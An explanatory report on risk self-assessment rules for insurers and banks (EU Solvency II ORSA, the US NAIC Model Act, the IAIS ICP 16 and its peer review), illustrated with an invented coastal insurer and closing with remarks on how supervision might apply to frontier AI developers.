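# Risk self-assessment rules for insurers and banks outside EU insurance law, and what they suggest for frontier AI developers

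## What a risk self-assessment regime is

A risk self-assessment regime is a set of rules that requires a firm to assess its own risks, write down the results and report them to a public authority. Insurers and banks in many countries work under such rules. The firm's staff choose most of the methods, and its board is responsible for the conclusions. The authority then has to decide how far it can rely on the firm's report, and regimes differ mainly in how they deal with that problem.

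The authority is a supervisor, meaning a public body that oversees individual firms, has access to their unpublished information, and has discretion to act on it. Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* traces this combination to bank oversight. Bank supervisors enforce fixed rules, but they also read internal documents, interview employees and require changes when they see a worrying pattern.

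### Why supervisors ask firms to assess themselves

A regulator can prescribe the equipment a firm uses, set a result the firm must reach, or require the firm to work out its own plan for reaching a public goal. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied this last approach in food safety, chemical plants and pollution prevention. US meat and poultry processors, for example, must find the hazards in their own production lines, set a limit at each point where they can control a hazard, and keep records that federal inspectors may read. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that the approach can work well when firms differ widely and regulators have trouble monitoring results directly. Its main attraction is that the people who know most about the risks make the decisions.

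Insurance meets both conditions. No two insurers hold quite the same policies and investments, and nobody can observe whether an insurer will pay its claims in a very bad year until one happens.

Saltmarsh Mutual, an invented insurer, covers houses along one stretch of coast. It has €60 million in assets and owes €40 million, mostly in claims it expects to pay. The €20 million difference is its capital, the money that can absorb losses before policyholders go unpaid. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which writes the global standards for insurance supervision, defines capital resources in nearly the same way, as financial resources capable of absorbing losses, broadly the excess of assets over liabilities (IAIS, 2026). Solvency is broader than capital. It means the insurer's financial soundness, including its ability to meet obligations to policyholders when they fall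 due. If Saltmarsh had put most of its money into office buildings that it could not sell quickly, it might have ample capital and still be unable to pay claims the month after a storm.

The law sets a minimum amount of capital, usually by a standard formula. Suppose the formula requires Saltmarsh to hold €12 million, and the company holds €20 million. Suppose also that the formula was designed for a typical insurer, whose insured houses are spread across a country so that a single storm damages only a few of them. One storm could hit all the houses Saltmarsh insures, so the €12 million requirement may be too low for its risk.

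EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment* (2015), written by the EU's insurance authority, address this gap. An insurer "cannot simply rely on the regulatory capital requirements" to suit its business. It has to look for risks that the standard formula omits, overestimates or underestimates. The capital requirement covers only risks that an insurer can quantify, so it leaves out others, such as damage to reputation or a bad strategy. The Basel Committee, which writes the international bank rules, likewise accepted that banks' business models and some of their risks vary too much for standard requirements to capture fully, according to IFLR's *PRIMER*.

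### The cycle, step by step

An insurer starts by listing its risks. Under the global standard, set out in IAIS's *ICP and ComFrame Online Tool*, it must cover all reasonably foreseeable and relevant material risks, and should state which of them it can quantify. Saltmarsh lists storms, a fall in the value of its bonds, the failure of its reinsurer (the company that insures Saltmarsh against large losses), and a breakdown of its claims software during a surge in calls.

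Next, Saltmarsh measures the risks it can. Its staff estimate that a severe storm would bring €30 million in claims, of which the reinsurer would pay €18 million, leaving Saltmarsh with a €12 million loss. They have too little experience of software failures to estimate the loss from one reliably, so they describe how a failure might happen and which controls would limit the damage. IAIS guidance allows this kind of qualitative assessment if it is detailed enough to be useful.

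A risk measurement is of little use until the company has decided how much risk it wants to take. Risk appetite is the total level and types of risk that an insurer is willing to take on to meet its goals, within the maximum it could bear. Saltmarsh's board has decided that the company should still hold the legally required capital after one severe storm. Managers turn this appetite into working limits, such as a cap on the number of houses they will insure in any one village.

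The insurer then runs stress tests, which work out the financial effect of one or more factors that could severely hurt it. Saltmarsh applies its severe storm and finds that its capital would fall from €20 million to €8 million. Saltmarsh could still pay everyone, but its capital would be €4 million below the legal requirement.

In a reverse stress test, the staff assume that Saltmarsh has failed and ask what could have caused it. One possible cause is the same storm combined with a reinsurer paying only a third of its share. Saltmarsh would then lose €24 million, more than its capital. The exercise draws attention to Saltmarsh's dependence on one reinsurer, which the staff took for granted in the ordinary stress test. Under IAIS guidance, reverse stress testing is mainly a way to find the right precautions, and much of it may be qualitative.

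Saltmarsh can now compare the capital it needs with the capital it has. It needs €24 million to absorb the €12 million storm loss and still hold the required €12 million, which is €4 million more than it has. Insurers call the €24 million economic capital, meaning the amount they need by their own assessment rather than the amount required by law. Saltmarsh could raise the money, insure fewer houses, or buy reinsurance for another €4 million of the storm loss. EIOPA expressly lets insurers manage a risk by means other than capital, as long as they explain which technique covers which risk and why. The comparison also has to cover future years. IAIS guidance suggests a horizon of perhaps three to five years, which is long enough to include Saltmarsh's plan to expand into the next county.

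The result goes to the board. Under the EU guidelines, the board steers the assessment, challenges the assumptions and gives instructions for what managers should do if a risk materialises. The insurer must record that challenge, and its full record of the assessment must be detailed enough for a qualified outsider to evaluate the work. Saltmarsh then reports to its supervisor, who reviews the report and may ask why the storm estimate is €12 million and not €16 million. Saltmarsh repeats the assessment the following year, or sooner if its business changes.

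### The incentive to flatter

Saltmarsh's shortfall depends on one estimate. If its storm model put the loss at €8 million, there would be no shortfall, and few people outside the company could tell that the model was wrong. The firm is the best assessor of its risks because it knows more about them than outsiders do. For the same reason, outsiders struggle to detect its errors, and the firm gains when those errors understate its risks.

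German bank data give an unusually clean measure of this incentive. In 2007 new rules let large banks use their own models to set the capital they held against loans, so a lower estimated chance of default meant a lower requirement. The banks moved their loan portfolios to the new method in stages, as supervisors approved each model. A company could therefore have loans from two banks at once, only one of which was already using its own estimate to set its capital requirement. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared such pairs and found that the estimates used to set capital requirements were 22 to 29% lower. For a typical loan, that cut the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

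The banks charged similar or higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than their models estimated. Banks that were short of capital reported lower estimates for the same borrower than other banks did. Yet Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the estimate when an existing loan moved to the new method, so banks seem to have underestimated risk without anyone deliberately lowering the estimates already on file. The underestimation was worse among loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to target it.

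This evidence concerns models that directly set a bank's capital requirement, so the bank had a stronger motive to bias them than it normally would with a written report on its risks. However, supervisors had approved all of these models in advance, and this did not prevent the bias.

A firm can also make itself look good by producing a polished document without changing how it operates. Coglianese and Lazer point out that what counts as good management is ambiguous, which makes a plan harder to judge than a measured result. EIOPA evidently had this in mind when it warned that an insurer does not comply merely by producing a report or filling in templates.

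### The EU insurance version

The best-known regime of this kind is the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment, or ORSA, in Solvency II, the EU's insurance law. Article 45, reproduced in EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment*, requires every insurer to assess three things: its overall solvency needs, given its own risks, limits and strategy; its continuous compliance with the legal capital requirements; and how far its risks depart from the assumptions behind the standard requirement. The insurer must use the assessment in its strategic decisions and inform the supervisor of the results. The ORSA "shall not serve to calculate a capital requirement", which weakens the motive that Behn and colleagues measured, although the supervisor can still impose extra capital under separate provisions. The original text requires an assessment "regularly" and without delay after any significant change in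 the insurer's risks. EIOPA interprets "regularly" in its guidelines as at least once a year. An amending directive, published on EUR-Lex, makes the annual assessment a legal requirement, lets small and simple insurers assess every two years, and adds analysis of the wider economy and climate change. According to Mondaq's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2025), the new rules apply from 30 January 2027.

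### Where regimes part

Other regimes keep most of this cycle but differ on points such as who may read the report. If Saltmarsh's staff expect newspapers to print their worst storm scenario, they have a reason to write a milder one, but if only the supervisor reads it, no outside expert can catch what the supervisor misses. Under EU law, the insurer sends its ORSA results to the supervisor and publishes a separate report on its solvency and financial condition. The NAIC Model Act, a template for US state insurance laws, keeps the insurer's summary confidential.

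A regime must also set how often a firm reports. An annual cycle gives the supervisor reports it can compare from year to year, but if Saltmarsh reports in January and buys a rival in March, its report is out of date. This is the reason for event triggers, which are changes in the firm or its risks that require a new assessment outside the regular cycle.

How the supervisor responds to the report matters at least as much. It may file the report, question the firm about it, or order the firm to hold more capital (a "capital add-on"). The bank version, called the Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP), feeds into a formal review that can result in a higher capital requirement for that bank alone.

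Finally, lawmakers must decide which companies to cover. A full assessment costs a small insurer proportionately more than a large one, and many regimes exempt small firms or require less of them. Corporate groups complicate this decision because a sound insurer may have a reckless parent company. The supervisors of a group's different parts often share information through a standing body called a supervisory college.

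### The proposal for frontier AI, and the missing measure

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, know far more about their systems than any government does, just as insurers know more about their own risks. Wills argues that supervision suits these developers because the technology changes faster than lawmakers can write detailed rules, and proposes starting with regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. Some developers already have legal duties to report on catastrophic risk, but they have no agreed measure that works as capital does for an insurer. Saltmarsh can use capital as a common unit for storms and bond prices and as a cushion if its estimates prove wrong, and its supervisor can require it to hold more. AI developers have no accepted unit for adding the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon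 to the chance that it escapes its developer's control, and no reserve they held would absorb the harm if either happened. The closest counterpart in an ORSA is the treatment of risks that an insurer cannot quantify, where it must identify the risk, explain its reasoning and show how it manages the risk.

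## The US insurance rule: the NAIC Risk Management and ORSA Model Act

In the United States, the states regulate insurance, each through a department headed by a commissioner. The commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model laws for state legislatures to enact. Its model law on self-assessment is the *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012), which regulators also call Model 505. The six-page Act specifies which insurers must assess their risks and what they must file, and leaves the contents of the report to a separate Guidance Manual.

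### Why the US adopted it

The NAIC adopted the Act on 12 September 2012, and the first reports were due in 2015. According to *NAIC Adopts ORSA Model Act* (2012), a note published the following week by the law firm Foley & Lardner, the NAIC believed the Act should make US regulation equivalent to Solvency II. The EU grants equivalence when it judges that another country's insurance rules protect policyholders about as well as its own, which spares insurers operating in both places some duplicate supervision.

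The Act also filled a gap in US financial reporting, which shows capital one company at a time. After the 2008 crisis, regulators wanted to see the capital of the whole group, including affiliates that sell no insurance, according to NAIC staff training slides in the papers of NAIC's *Financial Condition (E) Committee* (2026). The NAIC was already revising its solvency rules under the Solvency Modernization Initiative, which in 2010 had produced Form F, a report on risk management across an insurance group. Foley & Lardner expected Form F and the new ORSA report together to show regulators the risks from both the insurance and non-insurance sides of a group.

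### The duties, section by section

Section 3 of the NAIC Act requires an insurer to maintain a risk management framework to identify, assess, monitor, manage and report its material risks. An insurer that belongs to a group can rely on the group's framework if that framework covers the insurer's operations.

Section 4 also requires insurers to conduct an ORSA at least once a year and whenever their risks change significantly. The Act defines an ORSA as a confidential internal assessment of the material and relevant risks in the insurer's current business plan, and of whether the insurer has enough capital to support them. The assessment must suit the insurer's nature, scale and complexity, and be consistent with "a process comparable to" the Guidance Manual, which is looser than requiring insurers to follow the manual itself.

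The insurer keeps the full assessment and, under Section 5, gives the commissioner a high-level account of it called the ORSA Summary Report, on request and no more than once a year. An insurer in a group must also file with the lead state, which coordinates oversight of the group, even if that state does not ask. Instead of a single summary report, the insurer may submit several documents that together contain the required information, or a comparable report that it or a sister company has already given to another state or a foreign supervisor, translated into English if necessary.

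Section 7 requires the insurer to keep the documentation and supporting information behind its summary and to produce them during an examination or at the commissioner's request. Minnesota enacted this duty in 2014 in nearly the same words, as Minnesota Statutes' *Contents of ORSA Summary Report* (2025) shows. Section 8 keeps the summary and the supporting material confidential.

The Act defines the Guidance Manual as whichever edition is current, and a change takes effect on 1 January of the year after the NAIC adopts it. Commissioners can therefore change what a report should contain without a new vote in each legislature.

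### What the chief risk officer signs

The chief risk officer or another executive who oversees risk management must sign every summary report. The signer attests, to the best of their belief and knowledge, that the insurer applies the risk management process described in the report and that the board or one of its committees has received a copy.

The attestation is meant to deter companies from filing a polished report that nobody in the company uses, and it puts the named signer at some risk if they do. The signer does not vouch for the list of risks, the loss estimates or the conclusion that capital is sufficient, or confirm that any director read the report or agreed with it. An executive could honestly sign a report with badly wrong figures, as long as the company follows the process the report describes. The attestation requires much less of the board than the EU guidelines do.

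In 2025 the NAIC surveyed insurers, trade associations and regulators about the Guidance Manual, and one of the 25 responses complained that recent filings had arrived without the attestation. The NAIC committee papers contain the remedy, a two-sentence sample attestation for the back of the manual. In a letter included in the NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group* (2026), the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade body, asked that the signer state only that the board "is being" given the report, because a company may file before its board has approved it. The regulators kept the requirement that the board must already have received the report.

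### Who is exempt

An insurer is exempt if both its own annual premium is below $500 million and its group's is below $1 billion. Premium here means what an insurer charges on the policies it sells, including those abroad, plus what it charges to reinsure companies outside its group. It excludes premium for business reinsured with the federal crop and flood programmes. Saltmarsh Mutual, which has no parent company, would fall far below both limits and owe no assessment.

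Suppose an insurer with $400 million in premium belongs to a group with $1.2 billion. The insurer is small enough for the exemption but does not qualify because its group is too large. The summary report must then cover every insurer in the group, although the group may use several documents to do this.

An insurer with $600 million in premium in a $900 million group is too large for the exemption, but its group is not, so the commissioner can require a report only on that insurer. However, under the Guidance Manual, the insurer is still expected to complete the part of the report that assesses group capital. That part should cover the entire group, while the parts on risk management and risk exposures may cover a single insurer. Missouri's insurance department pointed out this mismatch in a letter included in the NAIC meeting papers, and regulators have left the question to a drafting group.

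An insurer that outgrows the exemption has time to prepare. If its premium first exceeds the limit at the end of 2026, its first report covers 2027 and is due by the end of 2028.

Commissioners can depart from these thresholds in either direction. An insurer above them may apply for a waiver based on unique circumstances, and the commissioner may consider the type and volume of its business, its ownership and its structure. If the insurer's group has companies in several states, the commissioner must coordinate with the other states' commissioners before deciding.

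The commissioner may also override an exemption and require a small insurer to maintain a framework, conduct an ORSA and file a report. Unique circumstances are again enough, and under the NAIC Act they include a request from a federal agency or a foreign supervisor. The commissioner may also override the exemption if the insurer's capital has dropped to the first level at which the US capital formula triggers intervention, if the insurer meets a legal standard for "hazardous financial condition", or if it otherwise looks troubled to the commissioner. The Guidance Manual adds concern about a rapidly growing concentration of risk, as there would be if an insurer like Saltmarsh doubled the number of houses it covered on one stretch of coast.

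### The three parts of the report

NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Guidance Manual* (2025) is the edition in force for 2026. Regulators approved its successor in July 2026, and it is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Both editions divide the summary report into three sections.

The first section describes the risk management framework. The insurer explains who is responsible for which risks, how it finds and ranks them, how much risk it is willing to take, what controls it uses, and how information about risk reaches the people who need it. It also describes its business strategy, which is the source of many of its risks.

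In the second section the insurer assesses each material risk under both normal and stressed conditions. Missouri's actuary Julie Lederer illustrated this with reserves, the money an insurer sets aside to pay claims. An insurer that has simulated thousands of outcomes can use the average as the normal case. For the stressed case, it can choose a level of claims with only a 5% chance of a worse result and calculate how much capital it would lose. An insurer without such a model could write down about ten scenarios for the coming year, say which is most likely, and estimate the loss in each. The manual prescribes no standard set of stresses because state regulators do not believe one set would suit every insurer. A commissioner may still comment on how severe the stresses should be and which assumptions to use. For risks that are hard to quantify, a written description may be enough.

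The third section compares the capital the group has with the capital its risks require, now and over its business plan. The insurer chooses the accounting basis, the time horizon, the measure of risk and the level of safety, and must explain each choice. It must also avoid counting the same capital in two companies, and say whether capital in one part of the group could in practice be moved to another.

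The training slides among the NAIC committee papers include a worked example in which the insurer calculates the capital for most risks at a level that losses should exceed only 1% of the time.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Catastrophes | 678 | 850 |
| Investment markets | 468 | 455 |
| Claims reserves | 728 | 835 |
| Underwriting | 625 | 721 |
| Credit | 58 | 50 |
| Deduction for diversification | −895 | −1,164 |
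| Operational risk | 199 | 210 |
| **Capital needed** | **1,861** | **1,956** |
| **Capital available** | **2,777** | **2,485** |
| **Excess** | **916** | **529** |

(The second column is off by one, presumably through rounding.) The excess shrinks by more than 40% in a year. Most of the drop comes from a fall in available capital, but catastrophe and underwriting risks are also growing, and the slides recommend that examiners look at those two.

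The deduction for diversification is there because an insurer's worst storm and its worst year on the stock market will probably not coincide. The insurer estimates how closely its risks move together, and the capital it needs depends heavily on that estimate. Without the deduction, this insurer would need 3,121 in the second year, 636 more than it has. According to the slides, US regulators do not approve such methods in advance. They expect the insurer to support its choices, and can test them afterwards.

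### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 edition made four main changes. It let the lead state ask for a group's international premium when checking whether the exemption applies. It made clear that reports should include captives, which are insurers owned by the businesses they insure. It explained when a newly covered insurer must first file. And it added that groups should consider whether they can service their debts as well as how much they owe.

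The 2026 revision grew out of the survey, in which regulators and insurers made nearly opposite complaints. One regulator wrote that some filers had removed significant information because the manual called the report a high-level summary. Another had seen risk descriptions that ranged from a phrase such as "interest rate risk" to full narratives. A health insurer reported that its peers' filings ranged from a few pages to more than 500, and that the length often reflected earlier filings more than the size of the business. Regulators rarely let insurers remove data they had included in earlier filings.

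The new edition organises the report around a few core questions, such as what the key risks are and how much capital they require. It puts general controls in the first section and controls on particular risks in the second. Insurers must also meet any filing date their state has set. Large groups that operate internationally may report their regulatory capital using the NAIC's Group Capital Calculation, a standard method for adding up capital across a group.

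In the most disputed change, regulators first proposed that every insurer show how much capital it allocates to each material risk, both now and over its business plan. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) objected in a letter included in the NAIC meeting papers. It argued that many life insurers plan their capital as a total, and that dividing the total among risks that interact over decades would be "an artificial exercise" carried out only for the report. NAMIC made a similar objection. Mike Yanacheak of Iowa, who co-chairs the group responsible for the manual, answered that capital exists to absorb losses, so an assessment is much more meaningful to regulators if they can see which risks are consuming it. The final text asks for a summary of how each material risk contributes to the overall capital calculation. This is less demanding than an allocation, but insurers must still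 provide a breakdown that some of them do not use themselves.

### How state regulators read the report

State insurance departments divide supervision between financial analysts, who monitor insurers continuously from the office, and examiners, who inspect each insurer at least once every three to five years. NAIC's *Financial Analysis Handbook* (2026) directs analysts to use their findings on an insurer's risk management in their solvency analysis, and to work with examiners on a plan for supervising the insurer. The ORSA report affects how closely both groups review the insurer. Under the Guidance Manual, an insurer whose risk management suits its risks may face a narrower examination than one with a weaker framework.

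Regulators review the report using a standard template. Draft revisions to the handbook (NAIC, 2020) set out the template as a form on which the lead or home state documents its assessment. The draft also made it clearer that regulators were expected to test and validate what insurers had written, and to record the results in the memorandum that examiners complete at the end of an examination. Analysts can also ask for the policies behind the summary, such as the insurer's rules for choosing reinsurers. If the report comes from abroad, the commissioner should discuss any concerns with the foreign supervisor and confirm that the report meets that country's rules or the relevant global principles.

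How well this works depends on who reads the reports. The NAIC handbook suggests a salary of $77,000 to $123,000 for a senior financial analyst, who handles more complex insurers. That analyst may have to judge a capital model built on thousands of simulations, although a department can hire outside experts. The states also check one another's work. Six of them planned to take part in a peer review in Kansas City in August 2026, with a seventh observing. Regulators there would evaluate how colleagues from other states had reviewed ORSA reports and used the results.

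### The case for leaving capital requirements out

According to the NAIC manual, the capital figure in an ORSA is the amount the group needs to achieve its own business objectives. It is not another legal minimum, which for US insurers comes from a separate formula called risk-based capital. The manual also says the report should draw on the risk information that managers and directors already receive.

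The argument for this design is that an insurer has less reason to skew its figures than the German banks in Behn and colleagues' study, and that a regulator learns more from a report based on a company's real decisions than from a form completed for the regulator's benefit. The insurance industry supports this argument. NAMIC calls the "Own" in ORSA's name a key benefit, and ACLI warns that a standard format may hide how a company makes decisions.

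Insurers still have some incentive to understate their risks, because a reassuring report may lead to a lighter examination and an alarming one will bring questions. The design is also harder to maintain whenever regulators want to compare insurers. In the 2025 survey, one insurer complained of requests for detailed figures that were laborious to extract and had no use outside the report. Each such request makes the report easier to review but slightly less like the assessment the company would have made for itself.

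### Fines for lateness, and none for poor work

The NAIC Act penalizes insurers only for failing, without just cause, to file the summary report on time. After notice and a hearing, the insurer pays a fixed sum for each day's delay, up to a maximum. The model text leaves both amounts for the states to set, and the commissioner may reduce the fine if it would cause financial hardship.

An insurer that files a shallow report on time therefore pays no penalty. A commissioner might argue that a report with whole sections missing is not the report the Act requires, but that argument would not apply to a report that covers every heading and reasons badly. Critics can fairly say that the Act penalises late filing, which is the easiest failing to detect, but not shallow analysis, which matters more.

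The Act was meant to work alongside commissioners' other powers. In most states, the commissioner can examine an insurer as often as seems appropriate. When analysts find a cause for concern, the options in the NAIC handbook start with a request for an explanation and progress to more frequent reporting, a targeted examination and a corrective plan. Ultimately, the department can restrict, suspend or revoke the insurer's licence. Every state's laws and regulations also include the standards for hazardous financial condition, according to a draft of NAIC's *Financial Analysis Handbook* (2025). The Act supports these powers by giving commissioners access to the documents behind the report and letting them use ORSA material in regulatory or legal action despite its confidentiality.

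This reply is persuasive for an insurer that is visibly weakening, because the commissioner then has a reason to act and strong powers to do so. It is less persuasive for an insurer that has comfortable capital ratios but understands its risks poorly, because revoking its licence over a thin report would be hard to justify. With such an insurer, the commissioner in practice has to rely on questions, requests and the prospect of a closer examination. The survey suggests that this pressure can produce longer reports, but it is weaker evidence that it produces better ones. Insurers complained that regulators kept demanding more detail and resisted attempts to shorten the reports.

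## The global insurance standard: ICP 16 and ComFrame

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) issues the global principles that a US commissioner can consult when reviewing an ORSA report from abroad. Founded in 1994, IAIS is a voluntary organisation of supervisors and regulators from more than 200 jurisdictions. It has no power over insurers and cannot make a member country change its laws, but its by-laws commit members to periodic self-assessments and peer reviews, according to IAIS's *Peer review of enterprise risk management for solvency purposes* (2024).

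The IAIS publishes its rules as Insurance Core Principles (ICPs). ICP 16 covers enterprise risk management, which means managing all of a company's risks together and in line with its capital. It contains the global version of the ORSA.

Countries have indirect reasons to follow the principles. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank use them when they assess a country's financial sector. A critical report can embarrass a government, but it carries no penalty. In 2013, seven insurance trade groups from the United States, Japan and Bermuda welcomed a report in which the IMF urged Brazil to comply better with some of the principles (Insurance Journal, 2013).

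### Principles, standards and guidance

Each ICP has three levels. The principle statement gives the essential aim, which in ICP 16 is that supervisors require insurers to have a framework for identifying, measuring, reporting and managing their risks. Standards set the requirements a country must meet to show that it observes the principle. Guidance explains how to meet the standards but contains no requirements. It uses "should" for recommendations and "may" for suggestions. Assessors grade countries on the standards, not the guidance.

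None of this text binds an insurer directly. The ORSA standard calls on Saltmarsh Mutual's supervisor to require an ORSA. If Saltmarsh's country never adopts such a rule, the insurer has no duty to conduct an ORSA.

Some people in the field doubt that guidance will stay distinct from standards. When IAIS consulted on adding climate risk to its guidance, one respondent feared that supervisors would treat supporting material as prescriptive, and that countries would get poor assessments for ignoring it. The *Summary of consultation comments on ICP Introduction, ICP 15, 16 Guidance* (2024) records IAIS's reply that guidance creates no new requirements. The fear has some basis, because IAIS discussed independent validation of the ORSA in the peer review as one of the "ORSA requirements", although the current text only recommends it "where appropriate".

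### What ICP 16 requires for an ORSA

The central duty is in Standard 16.10, which requires supervisors to make insurers perform an ORSA regularly, to assess whether their risk management is adequate and whether they are solvent now and likely to remain so. The standard sets no frequency, so an annual cycle like the American one meets it, and a slower one might too. IAIS recommends a new ORSA after significant changes in an insurer's risks, but only in guidance, whereas the NAIC Act requires one.

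Standard 16.11 makes the board and senior management responsible for the ORSA, which is a greater responsibility than the US attestation gives directors. If there is a validation, the reviewer can come from inside or outside the company, as long as they are independent and suitably experienced.

Standard 16.12 requires an ORSA to cover at least insurance, credit, market, concentration, operational and liquidity risks, plus group risk where it applies. Saltmarsh's concentration risk comes from insuring a single stretch of coast, and its credit risk includes the chance that its reinsurer cannot pay. The supervisor also decides which insurers must test themselves against a severe economic downturn and against trouble at the companies that owe them money.

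Under Standard 16.13, the insurer works out what financial resources it needs, given its plans and risk appetite, and judges both the amount and the quality of its capital. According to the guidance, an insurer may need new capital after heavy losses, and in a stressed market probably only well-capitalised insurers can raise high-quality capital. It would therefore be easier for Saltmarsh to raise its missing €4 million before the storm than after it.

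Standard 16.14 requires what the IAIS calls continuity analysis. The insurer projects its finances over a longer period than capital rules usually cover and checks whether it could still meet those rules. The guidance gives three to five years only as an example, and some supervisors go well beyond that. One in Western Europe told the peer reviewers that insurers offering long-term guarantees must look 10 to 15 years ahead, and that insurers with material climate risk must use scenarios of 15 to 30 years.

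Standard 16.15, on recovery from severe stress, changed substantially in 2024. Under 16.16, the last of the group, the supervisor must review the insurer's risk management, including the ORSA, and require improvements where necessary. The guidance recommends that supervisors see the main stress test results and their key assumptions, and have the power to order extra calculations. If the work is inadequate, the supervisor can demand more reporting or impose quantitative requirements such as extra capital. The IAIS advises against routinely imposing quantitative requirements, because that could undermine the consistency of the standard capital rules.

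Some supervisors have used these powers. One in Asia-Oceania imposed extra capital on insurers with significant weaknesses in governance, risk culture and risk management. Another, in Western Europe, barred an insurer from paying dividends because the insurer had not adequately explained its capital and liquidity.

### What ComFrame adds

The Common Framework, or ComFrame, adds standards for internationally active insurance groups. A group normally qualifies if it sells insurance in at least three jurisdictions, earns at least 10% of its premium outside its home market, and has at least $50 billion in assets or $10 billion in premium, according to IAIS's *Report on the second Targeted Jurisdictional Assessment* (2026). One supervisor takes responsibility for the whole group and works with the group's other supervisors, often through a supervisory college.

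ComFrame removes much of the discretion in ICP 16. The group must use a model to work out its economic capital. Its ORSA must cover the whole group, and the group must assess whether capital in one company could in practice be moved to another. It must also run stress tests for economic downturns and for the failure of business partners, and have a recovery plan.

ComFrame also requires an independent review of the group's risk management framework at least every three years. The reviewer may be an employee, but cannot have worked on the part under review. This review is the closest the global standard comes to a compulsory audit, but the reviewer only has to judge whether the framework is still fit for purpose and need not check the figures in each ORSA.

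### The December 2024 revisions

The IAIS adopted revised principles on 5 December 2024, and two of the changes to ICP 16 reduced paperwork (IAIS, 2024). An insurer can now state its appetite for exposure to other firms in its investment policy, and supervisors may let it include its plan for a cash shortage in another risk document.

The change to Standard 16.15 was larger. Under the old text, supervisors had to require insurers, "as necessary", to evaluate their options in possible recovery scenarios, and countries interpreted the phrase differently. Now every insurer must evaluate how it would recover from severe stress. Supervisors must use regular reviews and established criteria to decide which insurers must also write a full recovery plan. They must require one from any insurer that is systemically important or critical if it fails. Insurers, especially small ones, can base the evaluation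 on their ORSA.

IAIS made its climate changes only in guidance and left the wording of Standard 16.10 unchanged, because it considered the existing standards broad enough to cover climate risk. On the same day, it adopted a common capital standard for international groups. According to Linklaters' *IAIS adopts Insurance Capital Standard and updates existing qualitative standards*, IAIS aims to start assessing in 2027 how countries apply the capital standard. The United States will apply it through its own method.

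### The 2024 peer review

In October 2024 the IAIS published the results of its review of ICP 16. The review used the 2019 text and left out ComFrame. Sixty-seven authorities answered 65 questions, of which 55 determined the ratings and ten were open questions about supervisory practice. Seven experts from six countries reviewed the answers on paper and assigned the ratings.

The table groups the authorities by whether they come from members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), other OECD countries, or elsewhere. The FSB brings together the financial authorities of major economies.

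| Authorities | Observed | Largely observed | Partly observed | Not observed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FSB members | 3 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| Other OECD | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Others | 1 | 18 | 14 | 1 | 34 |
| **All** | **5** | **42** | **19** | **1** | **67** |

The low total in the "observed" column is partly due to a strict scoring rule. An authority earns "observed" for the principle only if it observes all 16 standards that apply to it. "Largely observed" means only minor shortcomings remain, while "partly observed" means the shortcomings are serious enough to raise doubts about whether the authority can achieve observance.

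The results for Standard 16.10, the basic duty to require a regular ORSA, look quite different. On this standard, 43 authorities (64%) were rated "observed" and 19 (28%) "not observed", with only five in between. The split makes sense, since a supervisor either requires the assessment or does not. The experts looked at substance rather than form, so an authority without a formal ORSA rule did not automatically fail. Even so, several authorities neither required a regular ORSA nor told insurers that they expected one.

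The overall ratings do not show most of this. Only one authority was rated "not observed" for ICP 16 as a whole, so at least 18 of the 19 that failed its central ORSA standard were rated "partly observed" or better overall.

### How far to trust the answers

In this review, IAIS faced the same problem that supervisors face with an ORSA, because its main evidence came from the organisations it was judging. Its report stresses that members did not rate themselves, but a footnote says that the process "relies on self-assessment" and a desktop review. Members answered the questions and experts rated their answers, so both descriptions are fair. Members also sent 292 comments on their draft reports, and the experts accepted corrections that came with enough supporting information.

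A supervisor has little to gain by falsely saying it requires no ORSA, so the 28% is probably reliable for the authorities that replied. The 64% is good evidence that a requirement exists, since experts can check the written law, but weak evidence that anyone reads the resulting reports closely or that insurers use them.

Only 42% of members took part in the review, with participation ranging from every jurisdiction in North America to a quarter of members in sub-Saharan Africa. If authorities with little to report were less likely to answer, the true share of members without an ORSA rule is above 28%. However, the review counts Lesotho and the United Kingdom equally, so the share of the world's insurance business outside any ORSA rule is probably much smaller.

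IAIS also uses a more searching method, the targeted jurisdictional assessment. It too starts with a questionnaire, but assessors then meet the supervisor and examine confidential documents. The second round, published in March 2026, covered Australia, Bermuda, Italy, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. IAIS found that three of the six had legislation on public disclosure of liquidity risk but could not show that supervisors reviewed what insurers disclosed. On recovery planning, some jurisdictions had no requirement or did not use the power they had. A review on paper could easily miss this kind of gap between law and practice. The assessment did not cover Standards 16.10 to 16.14, so it does not show whether the ORSA ratings would have held up under this method.

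The same report describes a self-assessment that proved useful. In 2021 Bermuda's supervisor asked a high-risk group to prepare a recovery plan. After supervisory measures, the group carried out one of the options in the plan, and its solvency indicators improved.

Ten larger markets went through the first round of reviews in 2022. They have since reported considerable progress on recovery planning, according to IAIS's *2025 progress monitoring of the implementation of the Holistic Framework supervisory material* (2026). This suggests that repeated reviews can lead countries to improve without penalties, although the markets reported the progress themselves and IAIS did not rate them again.

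IAIS is shifting from writing standards to supporting and assessing their use, according to its *Year in Review 2025* (2026). In April, IAIS (2026) announced that 80 jurisdictions took part in its latest peer review, on reinsurance, and that observance was high. It also publishes detailed assessments of individual countries, such as one of Oman in June 2025. But only IAIS members can see each authority's result in the ICP 16 review, so policyholders cannot use it to find out whether their local supervisor was one of the 19.

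### Principles without enforcement

The best argument for general principles is that they fit many legal systems. US states can meet Standard 16.10 through a statute and a manual, and EU countries through a directive and guidelines. A more detailed text would have forced countries to agree on matters such as filing dates and confidentiality, where their laws differ. The IAIS can also revise its text without waiting for any legislature. It published draft revisions in March 2024 and adopted the final version less than nine months later.

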